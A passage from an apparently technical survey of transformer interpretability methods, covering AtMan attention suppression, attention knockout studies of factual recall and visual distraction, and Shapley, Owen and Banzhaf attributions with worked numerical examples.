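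With text, the user can define the input groups directly. Deiseroth and colleagues split an employment contract of around 500 tokens at full stops, commas, line breaks and the word "and", then suppressed one chunk at a time. For a question about hourly pay, the method highlighted the passage that gives the wage as $10. It also found the date when the target was "2-11-43", though the contract writes it as the 2nd day of November in the year 1943. They report that the method also correctly handled a question the contract does not answer, about how many wheels a bike has. Using chunks is also faster, because the method needs one run per chunk instead of one per token. Aleph Alpha's service can score words, sentences or paragraphs, and by default uses whichever gives the number of scores closest to 30.

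### Agreement with human labels

To test AtMan, Deiseroth and colleagues compared its scores with labels made by people. For text, they used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs in which the answer to each question is a marked phrase. The paragraphs average 153 tokens, and the marked answers average 3.4. For images, they prompted a MAGMA model of the same size with "This is a picture of" and compared the scores with outlines of the named object in 27,871 pictures from the OpenImages dataset.

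Their "average precision" is the share of the total relevance that falls on labelled tokens. If the labelled token scores 6 and the other three score 2, 1 and 1, precision is 60%. The usual measure of that name depends instead on how a method ranks the tokens. The other methods in the table all use gradients, which trace the effect of small changes backwards through the network. The strongest of these on text was a method for Transformers that Hila Chefer and colleagues published in 2021.

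| Method | Precision on SQuAD (%) | Precision on OpenImages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Input times gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Equal score for every token | about 2 | about 56 |

The last row is a calculation, not one of the paper's results. If every token gets the same score, precision equals the share of tokens that carry a label. On SQuAD this is about 2%, so both AtMan and Chefer's method locate the answers well. Their precision differs by one percentage point. Chefer's method had slightly higher recall, which here means the average score of the labelled tokens after dividing by the highest score.

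On OpenImages, the labelled object fills 56% of the average picture, so an uninformative explanation would score about 56%. AtMan scores roughly 10 points above that, and the next best method about 5. Part of this lead may come from tuning, because Deiseroth and colleagues chose f = 0.9 and the threshold of 0.7 on a random sample of OpenImages and did not tune the other methods. They used the same values on SQuAD, so the text result is the cleaner test, although the margin there is small.

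The labels in both benchmarks mark where people locate the answer or see the object, which may not be what the model used. GPT-J might answer a question about a famous battle from what it learned in training. A faithful explanation would then assign the paragraph little importance and score lower as a result. If an image model recognised polar bears by the snow around them, a faithful explanation would highlight the snow, which is outside the label. Deiseroth and colleagues chose simple information recall tasks to reduce this problem, and it is reasonable to expect that the model often uses the marked phrase in such tasks. They also found that precision on OpenImages fell from 65.5% to 63.6% as MAGMA grew from 6 to 30 billion parameters, although the model performed slightly better. They suggest that larger models are more complex to explain, and don't expect explanations to match human labels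 better as models grow.

AtMan's clearest advantage is memory. Gradient methods must store intermediate results from the whole run, and Chefer's method used more than twice the memory of an ordinary run. With an 80 GB limit, Chefer's method failed on a 34-billion-parameter model, while AtMan still worked. Aleph Alpha's *AtMan* code page lists a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, for running AtMan on MAGMA, and an A100, a data-centre card, for the gradient methods. AtMan is slower, however. It took between one and three seconds of computing to explain all 144 tokens of an image, about ten times as long as Chefer's method, though its runs are independent and can be spread over many processors.

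Later comparisons have been less favourable to AtMan. Achtibat's *AttnLRP* (2024) introduced a gradient-like method that passes relevance backwards through the attention step, including the queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that AttnLRP performed best in an evaluation that included AtMan. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) adapted AtMan's code to a newer model, Llama 3.1-8B, and tested it on 350 questions from a later version of SQuAD. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how highly it ranked the answer's tokens. AtMan reached 0.315, AttnLRP 0.565 and random scores 0.113. Their method, MACS, which identifies tokens that receive strong attention in every layer, reached 0.601.

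The scoring in that test put AtMan at a disadvantage. Most of the methods produce a new set of scores for each word the model generates, and Lan and colleagues counted only the best set for each question. AtMan produces just one set for the whole answer. But it also did worse than AttnLRP and MACS in a test that doesn't select the best set, in which Lan and colleagues masked each method's top-ranked tokens and measured how much this hurt the model's output. Their memory and speed measurements agree with the original AtMan paper. On news summaries, AtMan added 1% to memory use and cut the number of tokens generated per second by 78%, counting only the articles it finished.

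### The claim about distribution shift

Deiseroth and colleagues give another reason to prefer scaling. Methods that paint over pixels or replace words create inputs unlike the training data. AtMan leaves the value vectors in the attention step unchanged, and the researchers conclude that it avoids this shift in the input distribution.

Leaving the values unchanged is not enough to keep the model on inputs its training prepared it for. Scaling a group's attention scores does leave the original tokens in place, with none blacked out, and every attention output in the first layer is still a weighted average of values computed from real content. But hard masking has both of these properties too, and it amounts to deleting tokens, which can leave an input that training did not prepare the model for.

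The values also stay the same only in the first layer, because the changed attention output enters each token's vector and the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from those vectors. With f = 0.9 in every head and every layer, the later layers may receive combinations that ordinary text never produces, such as a sentence in which "burgers" is present but almost nothing attends to it. A very small f would keep the run close to the original, because the output changes smoothly with the scores. How close it stays at 0.9 would need to be measured, for example by comparing the hidden vectors in suppressed and ordinary runs.

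When Deiseroth and colleagues tried different settings on OpenImages, complete masking of tokens always scored worse than their milder suppression. This might seem to support the claim, because we would expect this result if masking pushed the model out of distribution and scaling did not.

The masking condition may have done worse because it suppressed single tokens, while the milder setting suppressed similar tokens as a group. Masking one patch of the panda and leaving the rest visible should change little, with or without a distribution shift, and Deiseroth and colleagues read the result as evidence that information is scattered over many tokens. The paper also describes the masking condition as multiplying a token's scores by 1 − f. If that description is literal, the condition wasn't hard masking, since multiplying a score by zero leaves the token some weight.

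Agreement with labels and closeness to the training distribution are different properties. An edit could put the model in a very unfamiliar state and still have high precision, if it did the most damage when applied to the labelled object. Precision could also be low for an edit that kept every hidden vector typical, if the model relied on the background. A better experiment would suppress the same group of patches at several strengths, such as c = 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 in the additive formula, and measure both the agreement with labels and the distance of the hidden vectors from those in ordinary runs.

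### Steering output and training models

Scaling can also change what a model writes. In one example from Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)*, the prompt says that Lucas likes soccer and basketball and is about to do something today. The unmodified model writes that he will play soccer, but when "soccer" is suppressed, it writes about him playing basketball with friends. In another prompt, someone has bought a game and a party hat. The model first writes about wearing the hat while playing the game, but when "game" is amplified, it writes only about playing games with friends.

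These continuations are fluent and change in the expected direction, so the edited model still worked reasonably well on those prompts. But they are a few chosen examples, and fluent text is weak evidence that the probabilities behind it are reliable. Deiseroth and colleagues also found that the method worked better on models tuned for chat, probably because that tuning trains them to follow the input.

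*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2026) uses attention manipulation to train models whose written reasoning has more influence on their answers. The method learns an additive mask that identifies which reasoning tokens the model needs to reach its answer, rather than suppressing one token at a time. It then rewards the model both for correct answers and for reasoning that has more of this influence. Because it learns the mask through gradients, it can't save memory the way the original method does.

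Reasoning can influence an answer and still omit what decided it, so Höth and colleagues tested influence and omission separately. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, and they put hints in the prompt to see whether the reasoning mentioned them. Both results depend strongly on the length of the reasoning, so they compared their models with others trained only to write shorter or longer reasoning. Across three small language models and four benchmarks, inserted mistakes changed the answer about 4 percentage points more often in their models than in comparison models with reasoning of similar length. Their models' reasoning also mentioned the hints 5.7 to 7.7 points more often, and accuracy was about the same.

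## Blocking chosen connections in chosen layers

Hard masking hides a group from every other token in every layer. Attention knockout blocks attention only between chosen tokens in chosen layers, so that a researcher can test one route through the network at a time. It requires three choices: the source tokens, whose content may matter; the destination tokens, which may receive it; and a band of neighbouring layers. In every head of those layers, the program sets the scores that destination tokens give to source tokens to minus infinity. It leaves all other scores alone and finishes the run. With aℓ(t, s) for the score that token t gives to token s in layer ℓ:

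aℓ(t, s) = −∞ for every destination t, every source s and every layer ℓ in the band

The measured effect is the change in the output, usually in the probability of the original answer. Repeating the run with the connection blocked in a different band of layers each time shows where in the network the connection matters.

### What a knockout leaves open

Researchers call a connection from one token to another in one layer an edge. Suppose a 28-layer model is given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which it should continue with "Apple", and each word is one token. Removing "Beats Music" completely means hiding its two tokens from the three later tokens in every layer, which blocks 3 × 2 × 28 = 168 edges. A knockout that stops only "by" from attending to "Beats Music" in five layers blocks 1 × 2 × 5 = 10 of those edges.

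Information from the subject can still reach the answer through the other 158 edges, either directly in layers outside the band or through "owned" and the other words in between. A knockout with no effect therefore shows only that the model could produce the same output without those ten edges, and the model may still have used the subject. A large effect is more informative because it shows that the open routes could not make up for the blocked one. Even then, part of the change may come from disturbing the attention step rather than from losing the subject's content.

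### How a language model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout to study prompts like the one about Beats Music. Each prompt names a subject and a relation, and the model has to supply the attribute. They tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled prompts from the CounterFact dataset that it completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

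The blocked connections always led to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. They came from the subject tokens, the remaining tokens (which express the relation) or the last token itself. The researchers blocked them in a band of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the band through the whole network.

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking the relation tokens lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token apparently receives information about the relation first and the subject later.

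Geva and colleagues then left only one subject token unblocked at a time. The prediction's probability usually held steady if that token was the last one in the subject, and otherwise typically fell by 50 to 100%. This makes sense in a left-to-right model, where the last subject token is the only one in the subject that can attend to all the others.

To see what that token's vector contained, they passed it through the model's own output step, which turns a vector into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. Cancelling the updates from early feed-forward blocks reduced this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for the updates from attention.

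The last experiment examined how the model picks one attribute out of many. For 68.2% of the prompts, GPT-2 had at least one layer whose attention update to the last token ranked the final answer first. Blocking the subject reduced this to 30.2%. The answer had ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy that vector's top-ranked word.

Geva and colleagues propose from these results that recall has three steps. Early feed-forward blocks first add facts about the subject to the vector of its last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector. The knockouts support the order of these steps and the route the information takes. The claims about what the vectors contain depend on reading them through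 the output step, which the researchers describe as an approximation, especially in early layers.

The sizes of the drops are harder to interpret than their order, because blocking the last token from attending to the first position hurt the prediction whatever word stood there, and many prompts begin with the subject. When the researchers left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Both peaks were still visible, but part of their original height came from blocking the first position, not from blocking information about the fact.

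The effect also depends on the width of the band. In GPT-2, blocking the relation in a single layer made no significant difference, probably because the model processes it over several layers. Wider bands leave fewer layers through which the information can still pass, and they produced larger drops. They also prevent the model from processing its input properly, as Geva and colleagues point out, so the size of a drop doesn't measure how much information the edges carried.

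In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Mamba models, which use state-space layers instead of softmax attention. They found a similar reliance on the subject in the later middle layers.

### Information that takes another route

*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a study of visual distraction, shows that a null result can be misleading. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, one relevant image and five irrelevant ones. They collected 2,323 questions that the model got right with the relevant image alone but wrong with all six, and 4,118 that it got right both times. They counted an answer as right only if the model gave it under every rotation of the multiple-choice options, which makes lucky guesses rare.

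They then blocked attention to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 of 28:

| Tokens that could not attend to the irrelevant images | Failures repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 3% | 2% |
| All text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| Everything outside the irrelevant images | 56% | 5% |

Blocking the last token from attending to the irrelevant images did almost nothing, and extending that block to all 28 layers still repaired only 3% of the failures. Much of the images' influence travels through the question and the other text, which attend to the images and pass the content on. Testing only the last token's connection would therefore wrongly suggest that the irrelevant images hardly affect the answer.

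Blocking all the text in layers 0 to 8 repaired 19% of the failures, compared with 47% in layers 9 to 17 and 7% in layers 18 to 27. Blocking in the last band probably repairs so few because the text tokens already contain the distracting content by then. Blocking in all 28 layers repaired 57%, less than the sum of the three bands, so some failures must be repairable in more than one band.

Hiding the irrelevant images from everything else in all layers corrected 76% of the errors. This complete hard mask is equivalent to deleting the image tokens and leaving the other positions unchanged. The model had answered all these questions correctly with the relevant image alone, so the remaining 24% of errors presumably come from the gaps in the positions and the separator tokens around each image, which the mask left in place. A separate test is consistent with this explanation. Across three models,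 five irrelevant images lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, and five black images of the same size still lowered it by 3.2.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports an even clearer null result. It studies Laya, a small Transformer that chooses between options, such as whether to send a customer's message to "billing", "technical" or "other". A marker token precedes each option's name and one-sentence description, and the model computes the option's score from the vector at that marker.

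Blocking the markers from attending to the customer's message in all 28 layers left accuracy unchanged at 90.3%. The message determines the right answer, so the model almost certainly used it. Its content may have reached the markers through the question or the options, or in two further layers that Laya applies after the 28, which the block did not cover. Laya scored 89.4% without those two layers when nothing was blocked, but they could still have compensated for the block.

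Repetition in the input can also hide a dependence. *Thought Anchors* (2025) suppresses attention to single sentences in a model's written reasoning to find those with an outsized effect on later sentences and the final answer. It lists as a limitation that a later sentence may have several causes, each sufficient by itself. For example, if two sentences state the same total, each looks unimportant when blocked alone. Blocking them separately and then together would reveal the dependence, and Shapley values extend this idea to many groups.

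### How later layers compensate

The same redundancy can exist between layers. Suppose two layers can each copy the subject into the last token's vector, and either copy is enough. Blocking the connection in either layer alone changes nothing, but blocking it in both removes the subject. Adding up the single-layer effects would therefore give zero, even though the model's output depends on the connection.

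Real models can adjust to a block in subtler ways. A block changes the destination token's vector, and the next layers compute their queries from that vector. Heads outside the band may then attend to tokens they would otherwise have given little weight. Inside the band, the softmax moves the blocked attention to the remaining tokens, and some of these may carry the same content as the blocked ones.

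Khan and colleagues found a case in which one source of information hid another. They moved each option's name onto a different option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description. A version of Laya with ordinary fine-tuning did this on 66.9% of the questions. A version fine-tuned partly on shuffled names did it on only 11.2%, as if it had stopped using the names.

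The second version followed the misplaced name 55.9% of the time when the researchers blocked its markers from attending to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. The connection to the names still worked, but the descriptions had outweighed it. Blocking the names alone would have given little hint of this, because it only lowered the rate from 11.2% to 4.7%. The experiment doesn't show how much the names contribute in an ordinary run, when the descriptions are available.

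### Blocking an edge or removing what it writes

A knockout stops the source's content from entering the head's output and also shifts the source's attention weight to the other tokens. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues separated these two effects in *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text disrupts language models. In one of their examples, putting the sentence "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's score for "Berlin".

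Imagine a head that gives 60% of the last token's attention to the sentence about computers and 40% to the question. Suppose the sentence's value would add 5 to the score of "Computers" at full weight and nothing to "Berlin", while the question's value would add 2 to "Berlin" and nothing to "Computers". The head then contributes:

| Edit | Added to "Berlin" | Added to "Computers" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 3 |
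| Remove only what the sentence writes | 0.8 | 0 |
| Keep it, but scale up the question's part | 2 | 3 |
| Block the edges to the sentence | 2 | 0 |

Removing the write is the same as zeroing the sentence's weight after the softmax, which leaves the question's weight at 40%. Blocking the edges masks the sentence before the softmax, which raises the question's weight to 100% and multiplies its part of the output by 2.5.

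In this example, blocking more than doubles the head's support for "Berlin", although nothing the head wrote from the sentence counted against "Berlin". All of the increase comes from the redistributed attention. The sentence weakened the answer by drawing attention away from the question, not through its content. To test whether the content counts against the answer, one can remove only what the head writes from the sentence and leave the attention weights unchanged.

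Kukreja and colleagues made all three edits in twenty heads per model. They chose heads whose attention to irrelevant text coincided with weaker support for the correct answer. The table gives the change in the correct answer's natural-log probability when a paragraph of about 100 irrelevant tokens came before the question.

| Model | Remove the write | Scale up the rest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
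| Mistral-7B | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 |

The last column corresponds to a knockout. In Mistral, the irrelevant content was slightly helpful if anything, and the knockout improved the prediction only because the remaining tokens gained weight. The answer's probability rose by less than 2%. In GPT-2 XL, removing the content and giving the remaining tokens more weight both helped, and together they raised the probability by about 32%.

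Another of their experiments shows that little of an effect may pass through the direct edges. At the last token, they replaced the output of every head in the middle third of the layers with its output from a run without the irrelevant text. In four of the five models, this recovered 41 to 90% of the lost score for the correct answer. Blocking the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text raised the score by at most 0.17, while the losses in those models ranged from about 0.4 to 1.9. So most of the change in the heads' output did not come from these heads attending directly to the irrelevant text. More likely, the text had already altered the vectors they received, through earlier layers and other tokens.

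### Choosing controls

Any block disturbs the model to some extent, so its effect should be compared with those of other blocks. Khan and colleagues compared blocking different connections in the same layers. Stopping each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut how often the model followed a misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Stopping the markers from attending to the question, the message or the other options changed this rate by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer band. When the names were in their proper places, accuracy was 90.0% with the name block and 90.3% without it, so the block had not simply damaged the model.

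Blocking the question had far less effect than blocking the option's own name, even though it redistributed more attention. The question received 27.4% of the markers' attention on average in the middle layers, while the option's name received about 12% even in the layers where it got the most. Low attention to the blocked tokens can make a control look harmless, but it doesn't explain the result for the question.

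Khan and colleagues had predicted in writing that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network, but blocking those edges in layers 0 to 7 changed the rate by at most 0.6 points. A researcher who had tested only the expected layers would have missed the connection. Nine of their twelve testable predictions failed. The result also held for two sets of options that Khan and colleagues had not used to choose which components to study, where the rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%.

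Randomly chosen edges or heads are the easiest control, but often a weak one. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the output of their twenty selected heads with output from a run without the irrelevant text, and did the same for several comparison sets of twenty. In Pythia-6.9B, with a short irrelevant sentence, replacing the selected heads' output recovered 57.8% of the lost score, while replacing that of random heads recovered 2.9%. Recovery was 9.2% for heads from the same layers, 11.9% for heads with similar attention to the irrelevant text, and 23.0% for heads with similar selection scores. The selected heads still recovered the most, but their advantage was much smaller than the random comparison suggests. Likewise, a control group of tokens should match the tested group in size and in the attention it receives.

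Without such matching, some uncertainty remains, as a study of image segmentation shows. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) examined models that pass 576 image patches through a language model. At each layer, a simple classifier predicted what every patch showed. In some pictures it first labelled parts of a ceiling as sky, and later layers corrected many of these errors. When the researchers blocked all patches, in every layer, from attending to the ones labelled "sky", the errors disappeared sooner. When they blocked attention to the patches labelled "ceiling" instead, the errors lasted longer and sometimes increased. Averaged over many images, the pattern was the same whether the mistaken label was sky, ceiling or grass.

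General damage from blocking probably wouldn't push the results in opposite directions, so each condition partly controls for the other. But the two groups of patches can differ in size, and the published comparison has no random group of equal size. The blocked patches also couldn't attend to themselves or to others with the same label. Blocking "sky" might therefore make any patch look less like sky, whether or not the label was right. Applying the same block to pictures of real sky would show whether this happens. The classifiers were also trained on ordinary runs, so they may misclassify the vectors from a blocked run.

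Huynh and colleagues also tested a mask from earlier work that stops each image from attending to anything before it. In layers 9 to 17, it repaired 10% of the failures and broke 57% of the correct answers. They conclude that connections between images matter less for the distraction than connections from images to text. But this result is hard to interpret because the mask also hides the start of the prompt from every image, including the relevant one. Geva and colleagues saw large drops from blocking the first position alone, so the same effect may explain some of the broken answers. A mask that stopped only the relevant image from attending to the irrelevant ones would give a cleaner comparison.

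## Computing contributions from masked runs

Hiding two sentences separately and then together can show that either one is enough to support the model's output, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of groups. Methods from game theory combine the results of these tests into one number per group.

In these methods, a coalition S is the set of groups left visible in one run. The value function v(S) gives the model's output in that run, so v(∅) is the baseline output with every group hidden.

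Suppose a language model reads three sentences from a medical note and must say whether the patient has a high risk of bleeding:

- A: The patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner.
- B: The pharmacy renewed the warfarin prescription in May.
- C: The doctor doubled the dose last week.

Sentences A and B both reveal that the patient takes warfarin, while C matters only to a reader who knows which drug it refers to. Let v be the logit of the answer "yes", which is ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. The eight possible runs give these invented values:

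| Visible | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

### Probability, logit or loss

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a logit of 6 to 99.75% and a logit of 8 to 99.97%. Adding C to A and B raises the logit from 6 to 8, a quarter of its total rise from 0, but raises the probability by only 0.2 percentage points, less than half a percent of its total rise. The change in logit measures how strongly sentence C counts as evidence (it multiplies the odds of "yes" by more than seven), while the change in probability measures how much C changes an answer that was already nearly certain.

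A loss compares the output with the correct answer. Researchers usually reverse its sign so that a higher v means a better prediction. If this patient's risk were actually low, A would raise the probability of "yes" but lower the negative loss. Contributions to a loss therefore show which groups helped the model to be right, and these may differ from the groups that pushed it towards its answer.

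Recording only whether the answer is right discards most of the information. In the example, the model answers correctly whenever it can see A or B, so it still answers correctly when any single sentence is hidden. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that with such a measure, researchers who remove one item at a time can only label each item critical or irrelevant.

### Leaving out one group

The simplest contribution, used earlier for the dog's snout, is called leave-one-out:

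leave-one-out of group i = v(all groups) − v(all groups except i)

Hiding each group in turn takes one run per group plus the unmasked run. In the example, A and B each get 8 − 8 = 0, and C gets 8 − 6 = 2. These scores correctly predict what happens when a single sentence is missing, but they are misleading as a list of what the answer depends on, since hiding A and B together would lower v from 8 to 0.

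A and B are redundant, because either can replace the other. C, by contrast, adds something only when A or B is present. A simple measure of interaction subtracts the two separate effects from the joint effect. For A and B, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = −6, and the negative sign indicates redundancy. For A and C, the same calculation gives +2.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Applied to a model, his method reveals the groups one by one and credits each group with the change in v at the moment it appears. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

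| Order of appearance | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 |

Unlike leave-one-out, this method credits both warfarin sentences. Whichever comes first in an order gets the credit for the fact, and each comes first in half of the orders.

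Many orders share the same comparisons, so it is quicker to go through the coalitions. With N groups, the Shapley value of group i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of groups in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the groups in S come before i. For C, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for A alone and B alone, and 1/3 for A and B together. This gives 0/3 + 2/6 + 2/6 + 2/3 = 1.33, as in the table.

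Shapley values are the only contributions that satisfy four axioms, which Hertel and colleagues list:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to v(all groups) − v(∅), which is 8 in the example.
- Symmetry: two groups that have the same effect on every coalition, such as A and B, get equal contributions.
- Dummy: a group that never changes v gets zero. C does not qualify, because it has an effect whenever A or B is visible.
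- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each group's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two.

Other rules break at least one of these. The Banzhaf value, which Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compare with the Shapley value in *Dimensions of Power*, gives every coalition equal weight. In the example it assigns 3.5, 3.5 and 1.5, which add up to 8.5 instead of 8, so it fails efficiency. Leave-one-out also fails efficiency, with a total of 2. Leave-one-out and Shapley values agree exactly if each group always adds the same amount to v, whatever else is visible, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky overstate the difference when they say that leave-one-out values can't be Shapley values outside a degenerate case.

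Groups can get the same Shapley values for different reasons. Suppose another model added 3.33 for A, 3.33 for B and 1.33 for C. Its Shapley values would match those in the example, but hiding only A would lower v by 3.33 instead of leaving it unchanged. Equal values for A and B also don't prove that the model in the example used both in the unmasked run. It might have used only A in that run and used B only when A was hidden, which would give the same v.

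### The number of runs and the choice of groups

Computing exact Shapley values requires v for every coalition, so N groups need 2^N runs. Three sentences need 8 runs and 13 groups need 8,192. The 196 patches of an image need about 10^59, which is far more than any computer could complete.

Using larger groups of inputs greatly reduces the number of runs. Hertel and colleagues' electricity forecasts use 2,184 input values, such as the temperature at a particular hour. The researchers calculate that a common sampling method, which tries ten orders of the inputs forwards and backwards and replaces missing inputs with 100 draws from other data, would need 4,368,000 runs to explain one forecast. With 13 groups, it needs 26,000. A model that accepts masks needs no replacement values, so an exact calculation over all 8,192 coalitions of the 13 groups would take fewer runs than either.

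The choice of groups also changes the contributions. If A and B form one group, only four coalitions remain, with values of 0 for nothing, 6 for the warfarin pair, 0 for C and 8 for everything. The pair's Shapley value is (6 + 8)/2 = 7 and C's is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, down from 1.33, although neither the model nor the text has changed. Leave-one-out scores change more, from zero for each warfarin sentence to 8 for the pair.

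Naudot and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores from different groupings. A new grouping changes which coalitions can form and so defines a different game. They add that a group can score highly either because its members are strong together or because several of them matter individually. The grouping should depend on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the answer depends on the patient taking warfarin should treat A and B as one group, but someone checking which sentence to correct should keep them separate.

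### Groups within groups

Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, describe both levels at once. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that they are calculated like Shapley values, but using only the orders that keep members of the same larger group together. With A and B in one larger group, this excludes the orders (A, C, B) and (B, C, A). Averaging over the other four orders gives 3.5 for A, 3.5 for B and 1 for C.

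The values for A and B add up to 7, which is the Shapley value of the pair. This always holds, because the same values can be computed by first finding the larger group's Shapley value and then dividing it among the members by the same method. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property to explain predictions about networks that change over time, where each event is a larger group and its features are the members. SHAPformer uses it to divide the contribution of past electricity demand among seven days.

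Owen values also need fewer comparisons than ordinary Shapley values. *ShapBPT* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, gives the example of six features in groups of two, three and one. For a feature in the pair, its partner can be visible or hidden, and so can each of the other two groups, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 comparisons. An ordinary Shapley value would need 32. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) applies the same approach at several levels, from large image regions down to pixels. However, the method never tests coalitions that include only part of another group, so poorly chosen regions can distort the credit.

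### Estimating contributions from a sample of runs

When there are too many groups for an exact calculation, the most direct shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Revealing the groups one at a time in a given order gives a contribution for every group. A version called PermutationSHAP uses each sampled order twice, forwards and backwards. In the example, the order A, B, C gives contributions of 6, 0 and 2, and its reverse gives 0, 8 and 0. The averages are 3, 4 and 1, which are fairly close to the exact values.

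These estimates add up to 8, as the credits from any single order do, so a correct total isn't evidence that they are accurate. Redundancy makes them noisy. A's credit is 0, 6 or 8 depending on which groups come before it, so even with 100 independent random orders its average has a standard error of about 0.34. Reducing that error to a tenth takes 100 times as many orders.

Sampling orders works with any method of removing features. PermutationSHAP usually removes them by replacing their values in the input with values from other examples, but the same calculation can use attention masks instead.

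KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and looks for contributions whose sums best predict v:

v(S) ≈ v(∅) + Σ φᵢ over the groups i in S

Each squared error counts with the weight:

w(S) = (N − 1) / [ C(N, |S|) · |S| · (N − |S|) ]

Here C(N, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the fit to be exact at both. Fitting all the coalitions with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. The sampling strongly favours very small and very large coalitions. For an image with 196 patches, a coalition with one visible patch is sampled about 49 times as often as one with 98.

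KernelSHAP also usually replaces hidden inputs with values from other data, although its regression doesn't require this. It can be slow even with masks. When Covert and colleagues applied it to an image Transformer, the estimates took between about 300,000 and 1.2 million runs to converge, or half an hour to two hours per image. They used a faster variant that pairs each sampled coalition with its opposite, in which the visible and hidden patches are swapped.

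### A sparse fit to deleted text

ContextCite needs far fewer runs because it assumes that only a few groups matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) developed it to find the sentences in a prompt that led a language model to make a particular statement. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 ablations are enough to explain the answer, compared with the 98 that leave-one-out would take.

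For each ablation, the method keeps each sentence of the text with probability one half, deletes the rest, and records the probability that the language model produces the original statement. It then fits a linear model that predicts the logit of this probability from which sentences were kept, and uses each sentence's weight as its contribution. The fit predicts logits because a sum of weights could easily fall below 0 or above 1, which a probability can't.

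Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this choice by counting the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability at least twofold. They usually found only a few, even in long contexts.

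In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible and their effects were nearly additive, so the linear fit predicted the results well. The warfarin note would be harder to fit. An unpenalized linear fit to all eight coalitions gives weights of 3.5, 3.5 and 1.5, with a constant of 1. It predicts 8 for A and B together, where the real value is 6, and 9.5 for the full note, where the real value is 8.

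Those weights are the Banzhaf values from earlier. A linear fit gives this result whenever all coalitions count equally, so without its penalty ContextCite would estimate Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values. In a three-group example, KernelSHAP also weights all coalitions equally except the empty and full ones, so the two sets of contributions differ only because KernelSHAP forces the fit to be exact at those two points. With 98 sentences, the methods also sample very different texts. ContextCite almost always keeps between 35 and 63 sentences, so it rarely tests nearly complete or nearly empty texts.

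ContextCite's scores identify what caused a statement, which may differ from what supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, that sentence should score highly even though it doesn't support the statement.

### Learning to predict the contributions

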